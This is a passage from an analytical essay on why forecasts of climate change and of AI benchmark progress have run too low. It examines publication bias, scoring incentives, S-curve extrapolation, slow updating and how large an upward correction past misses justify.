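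The gap between abstract and main text was widest in the two years after the IPCC's 2007 report, when the average effect was 2.82 standard deviations in abstracts and 1.87 in the main text. It narrowed after "Climategate", the 2009 theft and publication of climate scientists' e-mails, which led to accusations that the scientists had suppressed contrary research. The pattern fits the idea that attention encourages bold claims and hostile scrutiny discourages them, but the timing could be a coincidence, as Harlos and colleagues accept. They also ignored whether each effect was positive or negative, so their figures show a preference for large effects, which need not be alarming.

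Climate sensitivity would be a more direct test, because a high value means more warming. Reckova and Irsova argued in *Publication Bias in Measuring Anthropogenic Climate Change* (2015) that researchers prefer to report high estimates. They collected 48 estimates, averaging 3.27 °C, from 16 studies. If researchers published every result, the imprecise estimates should be scattered evenly around the precise ones, but they were mostly high. Reckova and Irsova concluded that low estimates were missing, and that most of the literature was consistent with a true value between 1.4 and 2.3 °C.

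Ordinary physics could produce the same pattern. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. If feedbacks supply a fraction *f* of the total warming, the sensitivity is 1.2 ÷ (1 − f). Now suppose researchers can measure *f* to within 0.1:

- With f = 0.4, sensitivity is 2.0 °C, with a range of 1.7 to 2.4 °C.
- With f = 0.6, sensitivity is 3.0 °C, with a range of 2.4 to 4.0 °C.

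The higher estimate of climate sensitivity is less precise, although the measurement was equally good. Reckova and Irsova checked whether lopsided ranges could account for their result, but that check doesn't cover this case, because the higher estimate is less certain in both directions. The apparent gap in the literature may therefore have nothing to do with what researchers chose to publish. In 2021 the IPCC combined several lines of evidence and still gave a best estimate of 3 °C.

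An essay in the magazine Asterisk blames activism and litigation. It says advocates sought to link individual disasters to greenhouse gases, partly for use in court, and cites an Indian heatwave that one study found climate change had made 30 times more likely. The heatwave was only about 1 °C hotter than it would have been in a preindustrial climate. Both figures can be correct, because a small shift in average temperature can make an extreme far more common, so choosing the more striking one affects the headline more than the science.

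The essay makes a stronger point about RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions in which coal use per person grows sixfold by 2100. Many researchers called it "business as usual" and used it to calculate future damage. Anyone who took those results as forecasts would expect too much warming, even if the climate models were perfect. The essay raises this for openly polemical reasons, but its criticism of the label is reasonable.

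Pressure toward alarm and pressure toward restraint can coexist because they affect different stages of the work. A striking result helps a paper get noticed, but assessment authors write under closer political scrutiny and have more to lose from overstating it. Even the Asterisk essay contrasts dramatic claims about single disasters with the IPCC's more restrained findings on global trends in hurricanes, droughts and floods.

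### Did AI forecasters have a reason to be cautious?

A tournament can remove the unequal blame by paying people according to a proper scoring rule, commonly the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an AI system has a 30% chance of passing some score. The expected penalties for three possible answers are:

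- For saying 30%: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21
- For saying 10%: 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25
- For saying 50%: 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.7 × 0.5² = 0.25

A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* has an expected penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The penalty is lowest when the forecaster honestly reports *p*, and understating the chance by 20 points raises it exactly as much as overstating it by 20. In the notation of the sea-level example, *a* equals *b*.

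Hypermind's payments had this property. The prizes were small, and low stakes might make people careless, but carelessness alone doesn't favour low forecasts.

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the XPT was designed to reward both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Neither reward favours caution as such. Someone who persuaded teammates to expect too little progress would have made their forecasts less accurate.

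Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed, rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance but expects the others to say 10% earns the most by answering 10%. If everyone expects the others to be restrained, the method will reward restrained answers even if nobody privately agrees with them. This would bring back the kind of social pressure that Garnaut described.

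That problem affects the tournament's forecasts of human extinction and other distant events. It is a poor explanation for the low forecasts of 2024 benchmark scores, because the organisers could check those forecasts against the results. The same participants also overestimated progress on hydrogen and carbon removal, so they were evidently willing to predict rapid change.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published a median forecast for MMLU that was nearly ten points higher than that of Hypermind's paid forecasters and much closer to the result. If incentives explained the underprediction, the Hypermind forecasters should have done better, because they were paid for accuracy, while Steinhardt was forecasting under his own name and a foolishly high number would have embarrassed him. This is only one comparison, but Steinhardt probably knew the subject better, and that seems to have mattered more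 than rewards.

### Understatement among AI researchers

Social pressure to play down AI's abilities may have affected forecasts indirectly, through the research that forecasters read. Samuel Bowman, a language technology researcher at New York University, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that researchers often react to exaggerated publicity about AI by understating what the systems can do. In one of his examples, a 2017 experiment misled reading-comprehension systems by adding irrelevant sentences to a text. Later papers cited the result as a weakness of AI in general, although newer systems coped much better.

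Bowman thought these claims were usually well meant but damaging. They could make researchers less credible when warning about harms from existing systems, and leave society less prepared for more powerful ones. This resembles the least-drama hypothesis about climate scientists, except that the researchers wanted to avoid helping companies advertise rather than to avoid sounding alarmist.

A forecaster who relied on papers that understate what AI systems can do would start from too low an estimate of current ability, even if the tournament rewarded accuracy. This probably mattered little for MATH or MMLU, since forecasters could look up the current record. It could more plausibly have affected answers to broad survey questions, such as when AI will write a good history essay, because these have no public scoreboard. Bowman documented misleading statements about existing systems but did not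 test whether the people who made them also forecast less progress.

The XPT results give little support to the idea that a habit of resisting hype caused the low forecasts. If it had, AI specialists should have made lower forecasts than outsiders, but the tournament's experts gave higher probabilities to the actual benchmark scores than the superforecasters did. Those experts may not have been typical, since people who join a tournament about existential risk probably take powerful AI more seriously than most researchers.

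AI companies have the opposite incentives. A chief executive may attract investors and staff by predicting rapid progress, and may lose them to a competitor by predicting too little. If underprediction hurts the forecaster three times as much as overprediction of the same size, the best forecast to report moves to the 75th percentile, or 63.5 cm in the sea-level example. This is consistent with company leaders' predictions that came true late or not at all. The leaders may also have believed those predictions, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to start an AI company.

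### Which errors could this explain?

Norms and incentives are most likely to matter when a group has to make a public judgement, the evidence is weak and one answer is much more alarming than the others. The decision not to label the 2007 report's sea-level range a lower bound meets all three conditions, as does the report's brief treatment of very high climate sensitivity. Either choice might have been influenced by the expectation of harsher blame for overstating a risk than for understating it, or by ordinary scientific doubt.

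Professional norms and incentives can't explain errors that arose before anyone had to choose what to publish. They can't account for the weak response of the older sea-ice models or for the growth of China's emissions. There is also little underprediction of global temperature to explain.

Professional norms and incentives don't explain the clearest case of underprediction in AI. The forecasters who missed the 2022 benchmark scores by the widest margin had no reason under their rules to prefer a low answer, and they didn't have to agree on a joint text. By 2025, the errors on AI benchmarks went both ways. Epoch AI found that forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench. Reluctance to endorse hype may have lowered answers in the researcher surveys, but respondents had little to lose from a bold answer.

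Researchers could get better evidence about assessments by asking authors for private probability estimates before they meet, then comparing these with the published text. If the published figures were consistently lower, the group process must have reduced them. If the private estimates were equally low, the cause would have to be the authors' own caution or the evidence and methods they used.

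## Do forecasting methods explain the underprediction?

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster left out something that speeds up change, assumed too slow a rate of growth, or reacted too little to new evidence. People can make these mistakes without any fear of making dramatic claims, and a climate modeller could make them as easily as someone predicting AI benchmark scores for money.

### What the sea-level range left out

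The 2007 sea-level range assumed that recent changes in ice flow would keep adding the same small amount each year. The IPCC (2007) also calculated two alternatives. If the recent speed-up of the ice was temporary, the sea would rise 2 cm less. If ice flow instead grew in proportion to global temperature, the top of the range would increase by 10 to 20 cm, depending on emissions, and from 59 to 76 cm with the highest emissions.

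The scientists wrote that they couldn't judge how likely any of these possibilities was. But for the highest-emission scenario, the growing speed-up gave an upper limit 17 cm above the published one, and the temporary speed-up gave one 2 cm below it. Leaving both out therefore made the upper limit too low on average, unless the temporary speed-up was more than eight times as likely as the growing one.

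The range did include the extra snow that warmer air brings to Antarctica, which takes water out of the ocean. Models could calculate this effect, and in the highest-emission scenario it lowered the projected rise by 3 to 14 cm. But the range left out a possible increase in ice flow, which in the alternative calculation would have roughly cancelled the extra snow by the 2090s.

Sea level rose by about 1.8 mm a year between 1961 and 2003, which was 0.7 mm a year more than the measured causes added up to. That gap was no larger than its own uncertainty, but the IPCC noted that it might mean the projections were too low.

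### Carbon from thawing ground

Permafrost is a less clear case, because assessment authors can correct for what their models omit. According to *Earth system models must include permafrost carbon processes*, by Schädel, Rogers and colleagues, only two of the 11 Earth system models behind the IPCC's 2021 report simulated carbon from permafrost. Both used the same land component, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence. No model in the previous generation simulated permafrost carbon.

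However, the IPCC did allow for permafrost when it calculated the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. It based this allowance on field and laboratory studies instead of the models. Leaving permafrost out of the models therefore didn't necessarily make the assessment too mild.

The possible effect on temperature is also modest compared with total warming. Schädel and colleagues cite estimates that thawing could release 22 to 524 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so a release of that size would add between 0.01 and 0.24 °C.

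That may be too little, because models simulate the ground thawing gradually from the top down. But the ground can collapse when the ice in it melts, which speeds up the thaw. In 2026 Schädel, Gasser and colleagues added abrupt thaw and wildfire to a simplified Earth system model. This shrank the remaining carbon budget by 25% for a limit of 1.5 °C and by 17% for 2 °C, according to ICCI's *Permafrost Thaw and Wildfires Continue to Decrease the Remaining Carbon Budget* (2026). The percentages are large partly because so little of the budget is left. Another 2026 study, described in Gizmodo's *Overlooked Climate Feedback Loops Could Make Global Warming 30% Worse*, estimated that permafrost, fires, wetlands and other natural sources could together add 0.2 to 0.4 °C by 2100.

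Those projections are new, and nobody can yet say whether the older ones were too low. Omissions can also make projections too high, as with the aerosols missing from the IPCC's 1990 scenario. Most climate models also leave out meltwater from the Antarctic ice sheet. Fresh water at the surface tends to trap warmer water below, so this omission may be one reason the models simulated warming at the surface of the Southern Ocean, which actually cooled.

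### Why the MATH record jumped in 2022

Google's Minerva raised the MATH record to 50.3%, when forecasters had expected about 13%. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, reported the score at each stage of its development:

| System | MATH score |
|---|---|
| Best published result before Minerva | 6.9% |
| PaLM, the general language model that Google started from | 8.8% |
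| Minerva: PaLM with extra technical training | 33.6% |
| Minerva with majority voting | 50.3% |

The extra training contributed most. For this training, Google's researchers collected scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematical notation, and kept the formulas intact. A model about a ninth the size of the largest also improved, from 4.4% to 27.6% with the technical training. Adding voting raised its score to 43.4%.

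Majority voting means having a model solve the same problem many times, here 64, and submitting its most common final answer. Suppose the model gets a problem right in 35% of its attempts, and its wrong attempts give dozens of different answers. A single attempt will probably fail, but the right answer will almost certainly be the most common of the 64.

The models also wrote out their reasoning step by step, after being shown four worked examples. Forecasters in 2021 had good reason to expect little from this, because *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) had reported that models became less accurate when they wrote a solution before giving the answer. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have become useful only with larger and better-trained models.

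The value of technical training was easier to foresee. Hendrycks and colleagues had given a small model extra training in mathematics, and it then did about as well as a model 130 times larger without that training. But all the scores were below 7%, so a jump to 33.6% would still have been hard to predict.

Hendrycks and his colleagues also calculated that if the existing trend continued and developers only made models bigger, a score of 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Minerva passed 50% with 5.4 × 10¹¹. Like a climate projection, the calculation holds only under its assumption. It was meant to show that progress would require new methods, which turned out to be right.

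The forecasters who predicted 52% for 2025 must have expected new methods too, since larger models alone would not have reached that score. They needed to know only how much the methods would help and how soon, not what they would be.

Some of the apparent jump with Minerva was earlier progress that nobody had reported. Google's researchers also tested OpenAI's davinci-002, an ordinary commercial model, and it scored 19.1%. That was already above the forecasters' median for June 2022, although the published record was still 6.9%.

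### When does an omission lower a forecast?

Forecasts that extend a past trend already allow for some unknown inventions, because earlier inventions helped produce the trend. Leaving out the next technique makes such a forecast too low only if that technique adds more than earlier ones did, or comes sooner than the past pace would suggest.

An unlikely technique can also be missing from a median forecast without making it wrong. Suppose a new method has a 20% chance of appearing within a year and would add 30 points to a score. It raises the average outcome by 6 points, but the median may not move, because the method probably won't appear. Now suppose there are four such methods, independent of one another. The chance that at least one appears is

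1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

A forecaster who dismisses each method as unlikely will now have a median that is too low. Steinhardt learned something similar from his forecast for 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he notes that most of the improvements he had listed for MATH happened, although he had expected only some of them to. He also reminds himself to allow for "other" possibilities he hasn't listed.

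Leaving unknown training methods out of a benchmark forecast can bias it only downward, because a method that works raises the record and one that fails leaves it unchanged. Unknown climate processes can push temperature or sea level either way, so omitting them need not produce a low projection.

Even for benchmarks, forecasters can allow too much for unknown progress, as Hypermind's did on adversarial CIFAR-10.

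### Was the curve wrong, or the speed?

Benchmark scores often rise along an S-shaped curve. Progress looks slow while models can answer only the easiest questions, speeds up as they start to answer ordinary ones, and slows again when only the hardest are left. The log-odds scale turns that curve into a straight line. For a score *p*, the log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

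In 2021 the MATH record was about 7%, and Hypermind's forecasters expected 52% in 2025. On the log-odds scale these are

7%: ln(0.07 ÷ 0.93) = −2.59

52%: ln(0.52 ÷ 0.48) = 0.08

The difference is 2.67, or 0.67 a year over four years. After one year of steady progress the log-odds would be −1.92, which is a score of about 13%. The same method gives the other years:

| June of | Steady rise in log-odds | Steady rise in points | Forecasters' median |
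|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13% | 18% | 12.7% |
| 2023 | 22% | 30% | 21% |
| 2024 | 36% | 41% | 31% |
| 2025 | 52% | 52% | 52% |

The forecasters' medians follow the S-curve quite closely. The forecasters may not have done this calculation, but they clearly expected progress to speed up, so linear extrapolation doesn't explain their error.

But the record's log-odds rose almost four times as fast in the first year as the forecasters had assumed. The log-odds rose by 2.60, to 0.01 (a score of 50.3%), which was nearly all the progress the forecasters had expected by 2025.

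Progress over the next year was much closer to the forecasters' assumption. Adding 0.67 to the log-odds of 50.3% gives 66% for June 2023, when the record was 69.6%. Progress then sped up again. By January 2025 the record was 94.8%, so the log-odds had risen by about 1.4 a year since June 2023. Over the whole period they rose more than twice as fast as the forecasters had assumed.

The forecasters therefore predicted a reasonable shape for progress but too low an average rate. They also underestimated how uneven progress could be. If a single paper can produce as much progress as was expected over four years, a forecast for next year needs a wide range even when the long-run rate is right.

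When the starting score is 7%, a few easy questions can noticeably change where a forecast starts on the log-odds scale. *General capability* also argues that equal increases in a benchmark score, or in an index built from several benchmarks, need not reflect equal increases in ability. Although the log-odds calculation can separate the shape of a forecast from its speed, it can't show that the true rate of progress was constant.

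### Reasoning models and the faster trend

The next new method came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores for one such model and for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company. The score rose from 90.2% to 97.3% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and from 39.2% to 79.8% on AIME 2024, a harder contest for high-school students. The gains differ greatly in percentage points (7 and 41) but much less in log-odds (1.4 and 1.8). Someone who looked only at MATH-500 could easily have concluded that progress was nearing its end.

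Forecasters who extended the earlier trend would have underpredicted progress year after year. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. The record score on this index rose by 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning and by 14 for models with it. The record was 130 in June 2024. At the old rate it would have reached 142 by June 2026, but it reached 162. The first reasoning models started about 5 points above the old trend, and the faster rise since then accounts for most of the remaining gap.

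Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves by fitting each to early results and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three of the four measures of ability, the best fit was one straight line for non-reasoning models and a steeper one for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power per question at about the same time, so Epoch AI can't say which change mattered more.

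Todd's account of his own mistakes fits this history. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the two trends. On Epoch AI's index that would be 10 points a year, which is 4 too low but would have been 4 too high if the old trend had returned. A halfway forecast is a sensible hedge when two rates seem equally plausible, but it will miss in one direction or the other, so a single miss isn't evidence of bias. Todd says he also gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration, which is a more one-sided error.

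Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to one from 10% to 12%, but on a steady exponential trend it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%. On a log-odds scale, the equivalent rise is nearly the same, from 10% to 18.5%. The two diverge at higher scores, because a score of 60% cannot double. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

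Mathematical research surprised him for a different reason. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That was a mistake about what benchmark scores mean, and fitting a better curve wouldn't have fixed it.

### Do people react too slowly to evidence?

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues studied how people revise their beliefs. In a typical experiment, one bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. The participant then estimates how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag.

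Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue one divides them by the same amount. The four extra red chips leave odds of

(7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1,

or a probability of 97%. Most people answer between 70% and 80%. Edwards called this "conservatism", a fifth meaning of the word and one that concerns how far people move from their starting point.

Forecasters who think this way would have raised their AI forecasts too little after Minerva or GPT-4. However, the rules of the chip experiment make the meaning of the evidence clear, while a new benchmark record might come from a real advance, a lucky run or training on the test questions, so a careful forecaster should change their forecast less in response.

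Anchoring is a related habit, in which people shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. One Hypermind participant suspected that the current scores shown on the website had this effect. Nobody tested this by hiding the scores from some forecasters.

People also underestimate exponential growth. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an exponentially growing series of numbers and asked them to continue it. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* blames this kind of "exponential blindness" for the repeated underestimates of AI.

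That explanation fits the benchmark forecasts poorly. The 2021 forecasters expected progress on MATH to accelerate. LEAP's experts also accounted for exponential growth. In April 2026, they predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The Foundation for American Innovation itself puts the trend at a doubling every five to seven months, so the experts' forecast was at the slow end of the usual range. The result that almost matched their forecast came within weeks because progress had jumped ahead of the trend.

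### How to test for slow updating

Economists have a standard test for slow updating, named after Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, which compares how much people revised a forecast with the error that remained. According to *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023), people reacted too little if the errors tend to have the same sign as the revisions, and too much if they tend to have the opposite sign.

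Take four invented benchmark forecasts, all in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Old forecast | New forecast | Result | Revision | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 57 | +10 | +7 |
| B | 40 | 44 | 45 | +4 | +1 |
| C | 60 | 54 | 50 | −6 | −4 |
| D | 50 | 42 | 38 | −8 | −4 |

The test fits a straight line to the last two columns:

remaining error = α + β × revision

Here the revisions and the errors both average zero, so α, the average error after allowing for revisions, is zero as well. The slope is the sum of each revision times its error, divided by the sum of the squared revisions:

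β = (70 + 4 + 24 + 32) ÷ (100 + 16 + 36 + 64) = 130 ÷ 216 ≈ 0.6

When these forecasters revised a forecast by 10 points, they should on average have revised it by 16. A slope of zero would mean that nobody could have predicted the errors from the revisions.

These forecasters updated slowly, but they weren't biased towards low answers. Their forecasts were too low on A and B, where the news was good, and too high on C and D, where it was bad. Slow updating produces mostly low forecasts only when most of the news is good, as it was for AI mathematics. It can explain a run of underpredictions, but those forecasters would also be slow to notice if progress stalled.

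The test result also means different things for individuals and groups. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) explains that a positive slope in individual forecasts indicates underreaction, but in a group average it may only mean that information spreads slowly. A Metaculus median can lag because many users never return to update their forecasts, even if everyone who does return reacts correctly.

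Hypermind's forecasts for MATH allow only one check on whether forecasters updated too slowly. In 2021 their median forecast for June 2023 was 21%. A year later, after Minerva's release, they raised it to 64.1%, and the result was 69.6%. The revision closed almost 90% of the gap between the first forecast and the result, which doesn't look like slow updating. They did much worse on MMLU.

One or two revisions are far too few for a regression. Economists have applied the test to inflation, company sales and similar quantities, but nobody seems to have published one for AI benchmarks or climate assessments. The test would be feasible for AI because Metaculus keeps a history of its forecasts. The researcher would have to treat related questions as a group, since one model release can affect dozens of them.

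A straight line might also be a poor description of how AI forecasters' errors relate to their revisions, because some of those revisions have been very large. For forecasts of company sales, *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* reports that errors grew with small and moderate revisions but followed a different pattern for large ones.

For climate, the test would have very little data, because the IPCC revises its projections only every several years and the outcomes take decades to observe. The changes in its sea-level projections look more like overreaction than slow revision, since the projections were too high in 1990, then too low, and by 2013, if anything, slightly too high again. But these projections cover different periods, and the changes mostly came from new models and data.

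### The case of solar power

Energy forecasters also have a well-known record of underprediction. For years, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published scenarios in which the world would add roughly the same amount of solar power each year, but actual additions kept growing. If the world adds 100 units this year and additions grow by 25% a year, it will add about 1,026 units over the next five years, while a forecast of constant additions would give 500.

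*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* says forecasters underestimated solar power because people tend to assume that growth is linear. This description fits, since level additions make total capacity grow in a straight line. But the agency's main scenarios also assumed that governments would adopt no policies beyond those already in place or announced. Like a climate model's projections, they were conditional on their assumptions, and some of the underestimate arose because governments did adopt new policies.

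Forecasts of cost are a better test, because they depend less directly on policy. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, cost falls by about 80% over a decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

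Changing the forecasting method reduced the underprediction but didn't eliminate it. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with simple statistical models that extend past trends. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But every method underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Extending a trend reduces the error from assuming that progress will slow, but it still underestimates progress when the trend speeds up.

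The comparison also depends on the choice of technologies. Forecasters could extrapolate from decades of falling solar panel costs, but carbon capture from the air had almost no commercial record, and XPT participants were far too optimistic about it. The best-supported lesson from solar power is to take a long, steady trend seriously, which is little help with technologies that lack one.

### Training toward the test

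Benchmark forecasts have one source of error that climate forecasts lack, because publishing a low score encourages developers to raise it. Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH with more than five million practice problems to help models improve. Google didn't train Minerva on the MATH problems themselves, but it chose extra training material to make the model better at mathematics and science.

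Benchmark designers also tend to pick tasks that current models do badly on. Some of these tasks are hard because of a deep limitation in the models, and others only because no developer has worked on them yet. A forecaster who wrongly attributes a low first score to a deep limitation will make a forecast that is too low.

Reasoning models probably strengthened this effect, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found faster progress in mathematics and programming, where developers had concentrated their training. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained for such restricted conditions. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

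Forecasters can also overestimate this effect, as AI Digest's respondents did on SWE-bench Verified, or wrongly expect companies not to publish high scores, as some did on Cybench. Forecasting a benchmark requires predicting what developers will work on and what they will publish, as well as what is technically possible.

Measuring Arctic ice by satellite doesn't make it melt faster. If people respond to a climate projection by cutting emissions, there will be less warming than projected. Modellers can use the measurements to improve their models, as they did between CMIP3 and CMIP6, which brings the projections closer to the observed ice loss.

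## Should readers adjust the next forecast upward?

If experts have repeatedly predicted too little change, it seems sensible to expect more than they now forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues this way about AI. It says leading researchers consistently underestimate progress in their field, which leaves organisations and governments that rely on gradual, predictable progress badly prepared. A reader of the climate assessments could likewise treat the IPCC's figures as a minimum.

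Past underestimates justify adjusting the next forecast upward only if they came from a lasting bias, the bias is still there, and the new question is of the same kind as the old ones.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* takes much of its evidence of bias from Hypermind's contest and says forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023. That was true of MMLU, but Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd slightly overestimated progress on MATH.

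Forecasters may also have already corrected for their past errors, in which case a reader who adjusts the forecast upward counts the same evidence twice. In the early 2000s the sea rose about 80% faster than the IPCC had projected in 2001. A reader who therefore raised the IPCC's 2013 projection of 4.0 mm a year by 80% would have expected 7.2 mm, nearly double the 3.74 mm that satellites measured. Slangen and colleagues (2022) also found the 2013 projections highly consistent with observations. Overcorrection can lead to large errors, as when Maslowski and Wadhams predicted an ice-free Arctic summer by about 2016.

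The hardest thing to judge is often whether a new question is of the same kind as the earlier ones. The damage from warming depends on temperature, ice, rainfall and how well people adapt. Past projections were too low for some kinds of ice loss but showed no clear bias for global temperature, so they don't support a single upward correction for total damage. In AI, forecasts of test scores that were too low are little evidence of how fast employers will adopt the technology.

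The adjustment also depends on which past record readers use. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the best-known early predictions about AI underestimated how hard perception and common sense would be. Surveyed experts also tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. Anyone who applied that record in 2021 would have lowered their forecasts just before the largest underpredictions.

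### How large should a correction be?

Suppose each miss is the sum of a lasting bias, which is the same every time, and chance. Averaging several misses reduces the effect of chance, but not by much if the same events affected all of them. Let *r* be the correlation between the chance parts, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of *n* misses is then only as reliable as the average of

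N = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Four misses correlated at 0.8 count as

4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent misses. Collecting more of them hardly helps, because even a hundred would count as only 1.25.

The correction should be smaller than the average miss, since some of that average is still chance. How much smaller depends on how biased forecasters usually are. Assume that biases average zero across many fields, and that they differ between fields as widely as single misses scatter within one field. The best estimate of the bias is then

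average miss × N ÷ (N + 1).

For four independent misses, the multiplier is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Four misses correlated at 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.18 independent misses, so the multiplier is 1.18 ÷ 2.18, or 54%. If the forecasts were 10 points too low on average, a reader should add 8 points in the first case and 5.4 in the second.

These percentages change a lot if biases are rarer or more common than assumed:

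| Spread of biases between fields, compared with the scatter of single misses | Correction, four independent misses | Correction, four misses correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 50% | 23% |
| Equally wide | 80% | 54% |
| Twice as wide | 94% | 82% |

Nobody seems to have measured this spread, so 54% is only an illustration. It also depends on the bias persisting. If there is only an even chance of that, the correction halves to 27%.

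The AI Digest survey allows a rough test of adjusting forecasts upward. Hypermind's median forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2022 were too low by an average of 24 points. If the two misses are correlated at 0.8, they justify a correction of 53% of that average, or 12.6 points. Adding this to the survey's medians for the four percentage-scored benchmarks of 2025 would have cut the average error only from 10.1 to 9.6 points, even with the SWE-bench Verified forecast capped at 100%. Making the same correction in log-odds, which can never push a score past 100%, would have cut the error to 8.7 points. Either way, two forecasts would have improved and two would have worsened. The gain was small partly because the AI Digest respondents were a different group and were already more bullish.

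Asking an AI system for a second opinion may not add much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the error patterns of language models with those of human forecasters and found a correlation of 0.87 on questions from before ChatGPT. It suggests that the models absorbed human biases from their training data. If individual errors are as closely related as these patterns, a person and a model who agree count as

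2 ÷ (1 + 0.87) ≈ 1.07

independent forecasters.

### How the IPCC widened its sea-level range

The IPCC has responded to doubts about its sea-level projections mainly by saying more about high outcomes. In 2013 it labeled the range containing 90% of its model-based results only "likely", its term for a probability of at least 66%. This left the median unchanged, but for a bell curve it allows the true uncertainty to be up to 1.7 times as large as the models' spread.

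A reader can easily mistake a "likely" range for the full set of possibilities. If the range has exactly a 66% probability and the rest is split evenly, there is a 17% chance that the sea will rise by more than the top of the range. Willy Aspinall, a specialist in expert judgement at the University of Bristol, warned that looking only at the 2013 report's likely range would probably lead people to misjudge the risks.

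In 2021 the IPCC added a separate high-end case for sea level rise. Under very high emissions, it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150, according to RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)*. The Met Office's *Past and future sea level rise* says coastal planners should still consider such a "low-likelihood, high impact" case, even though its probability is low or not well known. The IPCC had faced the same difficulty with rapid ice flow in 2007 and had left it out of its range. A separate case lets scientists describe a danger whose probability they cannot calculate.

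Besides adding the new case, the IPCC raised its projections for 2100. But Slangen and colleagues found good agreement between the median projections in its 2013, 2019 and 2021 reports, which suggests that the increase was modest.

NZ SeaRise, a New Zealand research programme, applies this separation to local planning. It publishes "medium confidence" projections to 2150 and "low confidence" projections to 2300, the latter with much faster Antarctic melting. The IPCC plans to cover such risks more fully in its next report, and the outline that governments approved in 2025 for the physical-science volume includes a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events.

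### Asking experts for the upper tail

An engineer needs a probability to decide how much to spend on preparing for a high-end case. Structured expert judgement is one way to estimate it. The organisers first ask questions whose answers they already know, and for each question every expert gives a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. If nine of one expert's ten ranges contain the right answer and only four of another's do, the organisers give more weight to the first expert's views on the real question. They also favour narrow ranges, so nobody can score well just by being vague.

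Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used this method for Greenland and Antarctica in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. With high emissions, their 95th percentile for total sea-level rise by 2100 was above 2 metres. That is more than twice the upper value in the IPCC's 2013 report, although the two figures don't mark the same probability. The researchers recommended that planners consider a rise of more than 2 metres. With 5 °C of warming, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets' contribution alone reached 7.5 metres by 2200.

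These high values partly reflect links between the ice sheets. Suppose each of two ice sheets has a 5% chance of a very large loss. If the losses are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%, but if the same conditions always cause both, it is 5%. Allowing for such links raised the estimates in the 2019 study by about 15%. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* uses the same expert answers to show how ignoring the links can make extremes look too unlikely. Correlation therefore makes a very bad outcome more likely, as well as making a run of misses weaker evidence of bias.

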